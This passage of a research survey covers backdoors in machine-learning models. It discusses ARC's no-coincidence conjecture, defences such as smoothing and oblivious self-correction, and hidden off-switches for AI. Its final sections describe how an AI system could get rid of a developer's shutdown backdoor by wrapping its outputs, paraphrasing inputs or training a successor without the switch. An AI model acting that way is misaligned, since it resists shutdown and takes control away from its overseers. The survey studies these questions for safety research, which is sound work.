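The negative result on circuits also applies only partly to trained networks, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function. However, ARC points out that trained networks are already hard for people to understand, so a less formal kind of obfuscation could still hide a trigger.

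Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, sees a "silver lining" in the attacker's need for a secret key. Anyone who had the unpunctured key K could compute F(K, x\*) and notice that the program returns the wrong bit. For a trained model, the equivalent of the key may be the record of its training. The defender in the formal game sees only the finished function, but developers have the training data and can inspect the model at every stage, so they might see the harmful behaviour develop.

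ARC suggested changing the game to match this situation better. In one version, the defender would see every step of the attacker's computation. In another, the original function would have to come from a data set. A third would let the attacker choose the trigger, but only from inputs with some property that takes a lot of computation to check. A model that stops cooperating only when its input contains evidence that is hard to fake would have triggers of this kind.

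Christiano and colleagues expect mechanistic defences to work better against deceptive alignment than defences based on learning. A defender might find the part of the network that detects whether it is in training, since that part should behave differently on a trigger. The depth check shows that mechanistic defences can exist for decision trees, but these are far simpler than neural networks.

### Explaining only what would be an extreme coincidence

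Mechanistic defences depend on finding out how a network works. If iO exists, no method can do this for every network, because someone may have obfuscated the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a weaker goal. Many facts about a network may have no explanation, but a fact that would be an extreme coincidence in a random network should have one.

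The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

ARC stated its version for reversible circuits, in which every gate's output determines its input, so that the whole circuit shuffles the set of possible strings. The circuits take 3n bits and return 3n bits. A circuit C has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is an efficient verifier V, which receives C and an advice string, such that:

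- for every circuit with property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The case n = 10 shows how surprising P is. The circuit has 30-bit inputs, of which 2²⁰, or about a million, end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of these inputs has a 1/1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there would be about 1,024 exceptions to P on average. The chance of there being none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

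Some circuits do have property P. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones. Its advice string could contain this explanation. ARC conjectures that every circuit with P has some structure that a short string can convey to the verifier, while nearly all random circuits have no such structure.

### How much weaker the conjecture is than proof

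If the second condition covered all circuits without property P, V would accept only valid proofs of P. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof of unsatisfiability. Complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist. Replacing 100% with 99% allows V to accept some circuits that lack P, provided they are rare.

V has to accept some circuits that lack property P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ cases matter, and each violates P with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of violations is 1. About 37% of such circuits have P by luck. V has to accept all of these, and it has no obvious way to tell them from the rest, so it should accept any circuit that leaves the first n bits alone. An accepted advice string is therefore evidence that P may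 hold, but does not prove that it does.

ARC's earlier versions of the conjecture failed. One concerned circuits that always output 1. Many random circuits compute a constant function, so the property wasn't surprising, and V could check it well enough by trying a few inputs. Random reversible circuits behave much more like random functions. For large n, a random search for exceptions is also very unlikely to succeed, because only one input in 2ⁿ is expected to be an exception.

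The existence of iO doesn't refute the conjecture, which requires only that a suitable advice string exist, not that anyone can find it. If someone obfuscated a circuit with an obvious reason for P, the advice could contain the original circuit and the obfuscator's coin tosses. V could then rerun the obfuscator and check that the output matches the obfuscated circuit. But someone with only the obfuscated circuit might be unable to find that advice, so a proof of the conjecture would not by itself make real networks explainable.

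The statement could also be true for a reason unrelated to explanations. ARC admits that V might accept the right circuits even if V's advice doesn't describe their structure in any natural sense. ARC considers this more likely than the conjecture failing on a technicality.

### Aaronson's doubt, and random neural networks

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is sceptical. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he suggests that when a network has such an unlikely property, the usual reason may be "totally inscrutable and obfuscated". He still values the question because either answer would reveal something about the prospects for understanding networks from their weights. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose confidence that networks are explainable and change its research direction.

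Neither side has much evidence. ARC argues from experience that surprising patterns in mathematics tend to have reasons, but mathematicians mostly study patterns they have some hope of explaining. Aaronson also relies on intuition, and he offers no family of circuits that have P for no describable reason.

Reversible circuits may differ from neural networks in ways that matter, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which random neural networks could replace the circuits. A property is a coincidence only if a random network would be very unlikely to have it. The counting argument requires the network's outputs on different inputs to be nearly independent.

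Many random networks fail this requirement. In a very wide network with random Gaussian weights, each layer changes the correlation between the outputs on two inputs by a fixed rule. The rule depends on the activation function, the simple function that the layer applies to each number. With ReLU, two inputs with correlation 0 have outputs with a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two. The correlation approaches 1 as layers are added, so a deep random ReLU network treats nearly all inputs alike.

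Dunbar and Aaronson found that the correlations shrink towards zero exactly when the activation function σ is non-linear and has an average value of zero on standard Gaussian inputs. The reason is visible in the rule itself. A layer turns a correlation of 0 into

(average of σ)² ÷ (average of σ²),

which is zero only if the average of σ is zero. For ReLU it equals 1/π, the 0.32 above. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve through the origin, meets the condition. ReLU meets it too after one subtracts 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from its output.

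The result relies on an approximation for wide networks, and the width generally has to grow exponentially with the depth. Dunbar and Aaronson also establish only polynomially small dependence between outputs for networks of practical size, whereas the remaining dependence for reversible circuits is exponentially small.

They then stated a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks, in which the surprising property is that no input made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. As printed, this property is too common to be surprising. The network takes n input values and produces n output values, so there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, each with a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an all-negative output. A random network would have one such exception on average, and more than a third of random networks would have none. Aaronson's talk uses 2n input bits, which raises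 the expected number of exceptions to 2ⁿ, or 1,024 for n = 10. Dunbar and Aaronson say they are "agnostic" about whether their conjecture is true.

### Progress on related problems

A March 2025 post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, considers a slightly weaker version in which the 99% refers only to random circuits without property P. With an extra assumption, this version implies much stronger ones. Hilton replied that ARC is happy with either version, because very probably far fewer than 1% of random circuits have P. If that turned out to be false, he would abandon the conjecture, since P would no longer be a coincidence.

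Hilton also explained which coincidences need a reason. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen by chance, and the principle doesn't require an explanation for those. It applies when coincidences happen much more often than the number of possibilities would predict.

ARC has since concentrated on the more tractable problem of estimating a network's average output from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates statistics such as the mean and variance for each layer in turn. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that this is substantially more efficient than sampling for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of neural network, when their weights are random. The advantage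 could matter most for rare failures, which a sample of ordinary size is likely to miss.

These networks are untrained, so they have no learned structure to explain. For a trained network, the estimator would need advice about that structure, and the no-coincidence principle is the reason to expect that such advice exists. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a plan to collect the advice by watching the network during training, partly because iO could make the finished weights unreadable. He writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

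ARC had also hoped to detect triggers in real models by noticing when a good-looking answer comes from an unusual mechanism, an approach it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. The same researcher says that nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why trained networks perform well.

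## 2022 to 2026: removing backdoors without finding them, and off-switches meant to stay

A client who can't find a backdoor or recognise its triggers may still be able to make it harmless. Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, compared this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Anyone who plants a backdoor for a good purpose, such as a hidden off-switch, needs it to resist removal.

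### Averaging over noisy inputs

In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues studied a defence called smoothing. The client makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and averages the answers. If a trigger depends on a few precise details, such as the last digits of a loan amount, the noise destroys those details in most copies.

Their theorem covers models that output a number between −1 and 1. Let d be the number of values in an input and σ the typical size of the noise added to each value. The theorem gives two bounds:

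- Moving the input by a distance t changes the averaged output by at most e√2 × t/σ, or about 3.8t/σ.
- Averaging adds at most 2Lσ√d to the model's average error, where L is the most that the correct answer can change per unit of distance.

The bound on changes holds for any model, however malicious, but the bound on error requires the correct answer to change gradually and the inputs to be uniformly distributed over some region. A client who is unsure of these assumptions can still apply smoothing and measure the accuracy on test data.

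Doubling the noise halves the effect of a given change to the input, but it also doubles the bound on added error. For example, if an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255, L is 0.0001 and σ is 5, the added error is at most 0.1. But the theorem still allows the output to move by 0.77 when a single pixel changes by one brightness level, so it guarantees very little here.

For models that sort inputs into categories, the client takes the most common answer instead of the average. *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, Alam and Saalmann, 2026) gives a more useful bound for this case that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If a fraction p of the noisy copies give the most common answer, no change to the input smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 5, this limit is about 11.6 if 99% of the copies agree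 and about 1.3 if 60% do.

An attacker can get around smoothing by using larger changes than the client expects. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would let their signature backdoor survive the noise. The client could add more noise, but too much makes the model useless on ordinary inputs.

An attacker can also corrupt a whole neighbourhood of inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that sells the US tax authority a fraud detector with a secret blacklist of people to audit. The company could make the model give the wrong answer on a blacklisted person's tax return and on every return close to it. Adding noise to the return then only produces more wrong answers. The model's overall accuracy hardly changes, because the neighbourhood is such a small part of all possible returns.

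Another remedy is to train the model a little further on clean data. The 2022 paper shows that this can fail completely. It converts any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer and the same outputs, that gradient descent never changes. Gradient descent is the standard training method, and it adjusts each weight according to how a slight change to that weight alone would affect the error. The converted network has enough redundancy that a slight change to any single weight does not affect the error, so no weight changes. A client could easily notice that training had no effect, but would still have the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues left open how well the backdoors they hid in random weights could survive further training.

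### Correcting a model with its own answers

Smoothing fails on the blacklist because it queries the model only near the suspicious input. The 2024 paper proposes an oblivious defence, which queries the model on random inputs and uses its answers to work out the answer on the suspicious one. This is possible when the correct answers are randomly self-reducible, meaning that the answer on any input can be computed from the answers on random ones. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s, partly to correct faulty programs.

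The simplest example is a linear function over bits. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain fixed positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. For any two strings x and r,

f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r),

where + adds bits modulo 2, position by position. It follows that f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r). The supplier's model M is right on 99% of all inputs, but an attacker chose the other 1%. To find f(x), the client draws a random string r and computes M(x + r) + M(r). It repeats this with fresh random strings and takes the most common result.

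For instance, let f be the sum of the first and third bits mod 2, and let x = 1011, so that f(x) = 1 + 1 = 0. If r = 0110, then x + r = 1101. The correct answers on 1101 and 0110 are both 1, and their sum is 0, which equals f(x).

Since r is uniformly random, x + r is uniformly random too, whatever x is. Each query so has at most a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, and the sum is wrong at most 2% of the time. With 21 repetitions, the majority answer is wrong with probability below one in 10 trillion. The attacker may have picked x and made M wrong on it, but the client almost never queries M on x itself, so the backdoor has no effect even if no efficient test could have found it.

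### What the defence guarantees

The formal definition uses a simulator, as virtual black-box obfuscation does. The defence A can query the model M and draw correctly labelled examples from the real distribution D, while the simulator has access only to D. In the version that Vafa and colleagues give, A is secure for D if a single simulator exists such that, for every sufficiently accurate M:

- on every input, A's answer has almost the same distribution as the simulator's;
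- A's answers are accurate on average;
- A costs much less than training a new model on examples from D.

Without seeing any model the supplier might choose, the simulator produces nearly the same answers that the client gets, so the supplier gains almost no influence over those answers by choosing one accurate model over another.

The limit on the defence's computation rules out a trivial solution, in which the client throws M away and trains a new model. The simulator can be slow. If it took as little computation as the defence, the client could run the simulator and would not need M.

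The guarantee requires M to be accurate and the correct answers to have a suitable structure. The client can check M's accuracy on a sample of labelled examples, but in general has to assume the structure. Goldwasser and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable because the attacker controls the model but not the facts it is supposed to predict.

In the game that Christiano, Hilton and colleagues used for recognising triggers, the attacker picks the original function and the trigger is random. By contrast, an oblivious defence has to work on inputs that the attacker picks, but the attacker doesn't control the correct answers. The obfuscated functions that defeat every efficient defender in that game are not counterexamples to the oblivious defence, because they lack the structure it assumes.

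A defence needs the correct answers to have some structure. If they were unrelated random bits, M's answers on other inputs would reveal nothing about x. The 2024 paper shows that, in this case, training with about 2(k + q) examples would do as well as any defence that uses k examples and q queries, so the client would gain almost nothing from the supplier's model.

For linear functions over bits, a client might be unable to train its own model but still be able to use an untrusted one safely. If some of the labelled training examples are wrong, working out which bits matter is the problem of learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Finding those bits is easy for a client that can query a mostly correct model.

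### Polynomials and real numbers

The same idea works for polynomials modulo a prime. A polynomial of degree 3 in 1,000 variables can have about 168 million coefficients, so learning it from scratch takes a very large number of examples. To find f(x), the client picks a random direction b and queries M on x + b, x + 2b, x + 3b and x + 4b. Each point is uniformly random by itself, though all four lie on a line through x. Along that line, f is a polynomial of degree 3 in a single variable, so four correct values determine it and give its value at x. If M errs on at most one input in 12, all four answers are right at least two thirds of the time. The client repeats this with new random directions and takes a majority vote to make the chance of error small.

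If the inputs are real numbers in a bounded region, x − r may fall outside the region or in a part where the attacker has made M unreliable. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a line through x so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. For a linear function, the client fits a straight line through M's two answers and computes its value at x, then repeats this and takes the median.

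Suppose the region is a ball in 100 dimensions and x is its centre. The correct method then picks points close to the surface nearly every time. The part of the ball within half a radius of x contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume, so an attacker could corrupt all of it without affecting M's measured accuracy. Picking the points evenly along the line would not work, because half of them would lie in that part.

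Since those points are usually far from x, small errors in M's answers grow. For a linear function of n variables, M must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs to guarantee a corrected answer within δ, which is 0.0005 when n = 100 and δ = 1. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the margin of δ. If the noise in the real data isn't malicious, an improved method reduces the growth in error from order n to order n⁰·⁹ and removes any systematic bias. For polynomials of degree d, errors grow by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ, which is about 160,000 for 100 variables and degree 2, ignoring constant factors.

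### Rebuilding the whole model

The methods so far are local, meaning they correct the answer on one input at a time. A global defence produces an entire clean model, and the 2024 paper gives one for Fourier-heavy functions. If 1 stands for yes and −1 for no, any yes-or-no function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities. The function is Fourier-heavy if none of its non-zero weights is close to zero. Examples include functions that depend on only about log n of the bits, and decision trees of depth log n.

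The client runs an algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin, which queries M and lists every parity with a large weight in M. If M is accurate enough, these are exactly the parities in the correct function, whatever the attacker did. The client then estimates their weights from fresh labelled examples, so M affects the new model only through this list. Even a tester with unlimited time can hardly distinguish the new model from one built without M.

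The best known methods for learning these functions from random examples take time that grows like n to the power log n, while the global defence takes polynomial time. But the defence must start with a very accurate model. For decision trees of depth 7 on 128-bit inputs, the theorem applies only if M is wrong on fewer than two inputs in a million.

| Correct answers are close to | Type of defence | Fresh labelled examples | Result |
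|---|---|---|---|
| a Fourier-heavy function of bits | global | needed | a complete clean model |
| a linear function of real numbers | local | needed only for the improved version | an answer within a known margin |
| a low-degree polynomial of real numbers | local | not needed | an answer within a known margin, but errors grow quickly |

### How far this is from language models

All three theorems assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a known set. Text isn't distributed this way, since a random string of letters is gibberish. There is also no known way to work out the right answer to a prompt from the answers to random ones. April 2026 lecture notes by Vafa and colleagues list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way.

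In *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan points to a possible lead. A language model can be described by a table with a row for every opening text and a column for every continuation, where each cell holds the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that continuation after that opening. In 2025 two groups of researchers found that a few rows of such tables approximately determine the others. In one example, the row for the opening of a children's story is close to a weighted sum of rows for nonsense phrases such as "afford haircut than show Ben". It might therefore be possible to predict how a model will continue a story by querying it only on nonsense.

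This falls well short of a defence, because an oblivious defence needs a property of the correct answers and the pattern is a property of language models. A malicious supplier doesn't have to build a model that follows the pattern. Nonsense phrases are also rare in the data a client would use to test the model's accuracy, so the supplier could corrupt the answers to them with little risk of detection. The client would also need a trustworthy source for the weights in the sum.

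Every defence in the 2024 paper treats M as a black box. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that using M's weights, or at least assuming that M is a particular kind of network, might extend the method to more realistic problems.

### A hidden off-switch

Some people would like to plant a backdoor that nobody can remove. One concern about very capable AI systems is that they would have a reason to disable their off-switches, because a system can't achieve its goal once it's turned off. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), Aaronson proposed using an undetectable backdoor to prevent a system from disabling its off-switch. The developers would train the system to shut down, or enter a mode in which people can control it, when it receives an input that only the developers know.

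Aaronson argued that the off-switch could work even against a system that suspected the backdoor and could edit its own weights. To remove the off-switch, the system would have to rebuild itself from scratch, which might destroy abilities it wanted to keep. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether such backdoors were possible in deep networks. People would also have to guard the key, since the system would have a strong reason to look for it.

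In a talk in October 2025, Aaronson raised a more basic objection, which is that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. He described two ways for a system to get rid of the off-switch without finding it:

- It could put itself inside a simple program that checks everything it produces. If the output looks like the result of a shutdown command, the program replaces it with something else.
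- It could train a second system with the same goals and no off-switch.

The wrapper program relies on a shutdown being easy to recognise. The backdoors in the earlier examples have less obvious effects. When a bank's model approves a fraudulent loan, the approval looks like any other, so a program that checks only the model's answer can't detect the fraud. A control mode might also be harder to block than an off-switch, if its effects looked more like the system's ordinary behaviour.

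Another method, based on smoothing, is to paraphrase every message before the system processes it. This would probably destroy an exact password with little downside. The developers could respond with a command that survives paraphrasing, just as an error-correcting code protects a signature from noise.

The second system avoids the off-switch for a different reason. If it learns from the first system's answers to ordinary inputs, its training examples will almost never include the secret command. The rarity of triggers hides a backdoor from testers and also keeps it out of a copy trained this way.

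Any method that helps a client remove a malicious backdoor could also help an AI system remove a benign one, such as an off-switch. If an oblivious defence existed for language models, a system could run it on itself and disable any off-switch without detecting whether one was there.

### What "unremovable" could mean

No backdoor can be absolutely unremovable, because anyone with enough data and computing power can discard the model and train another. Aaronson therefore suggested a weaker goal, a backdoor that can't be removed without the model losing more of its abilities than its goals would justify. He left the formal definition as an open research problem. In a comment on the talk, Matt MacDermott pointed to a new paper on the same idea, *Password-Activated Shutdown Protocols for Misaligned Frontier Agents* by Williams and colleagues.

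A definition would have to specify who is trying to remove the backdoor and what they can use. A thief might have only the weights, while the developers' own system might also be able to write new code, read the training data and use a lot of computing power. The definition would also need a test for whether the backdoor is gone, and a measure of capability to replace Aaronson's phrase about what the model wants.

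For example, a definition might require that nobody who spends less than a tenth of the original training cost can produce a system that ignores the command and still scores within five percentage points of the original on an agreed set of tests. The spending limit excludes full retraining. An ordinary shutdown command does not meet this definition, because the wrapper program is cheap and leaves the scores almost unchanged. Excluding wrappers would make the definition easier to meet, but it would then give no assurance about a system that can write code. The off-switch would have to share some mechanism with abilities the system needs, so that blocking the off-switch damaged those abilities.

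The definition of oblivious defence already contains a suitable baseline, because it counts only methods that take far fewer resources than training a new model. One could call a backdoor unremovable if no such method can remove it. When the correct answers are random bits, the 2024 paper's negative result shows that backdoors can be unremovable in this sense by removers that only query the model. But nobody trains models on random bits, and a system trying to remove its own off-switch may be able to read its weights. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that obfuscating a model might make a backdoor harder to remove while preserving the model's function, but obfuscation would not stop a wrapper, which works without access to the model's internals.

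The definition of watermarking in the 2001 obfuscation paper suggests another baseline, someone who can only query the program. By that standard, an off-switch would be no easier to remove with access to the weights than with queries alone. That may not be much protection, since queries are enough to train a second system. Vaikuntanathan also lists the existence of unremovable watermarks for AI as an open problem.

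Weakening "nobody can remove it" to "removing it takes nearly as much work as retraining" resembles the move from virtual black-box obfuscation to indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Both replace an absolute guarantee with a comparison, which in iO is between the obfuscated program and others of the same size and function.

"Same size" and "same function" have precise meanings for circuits, so researchers could study what iO implied for more than a decade before anyone had a candidate construction. "Nearly as capable" has no precise meaning for an AI system. The cost of retraining also changes with hardware, data and training methods, so a backdoor that was too expensive to remove when the developers planted it could become cheap to remove a few years later.
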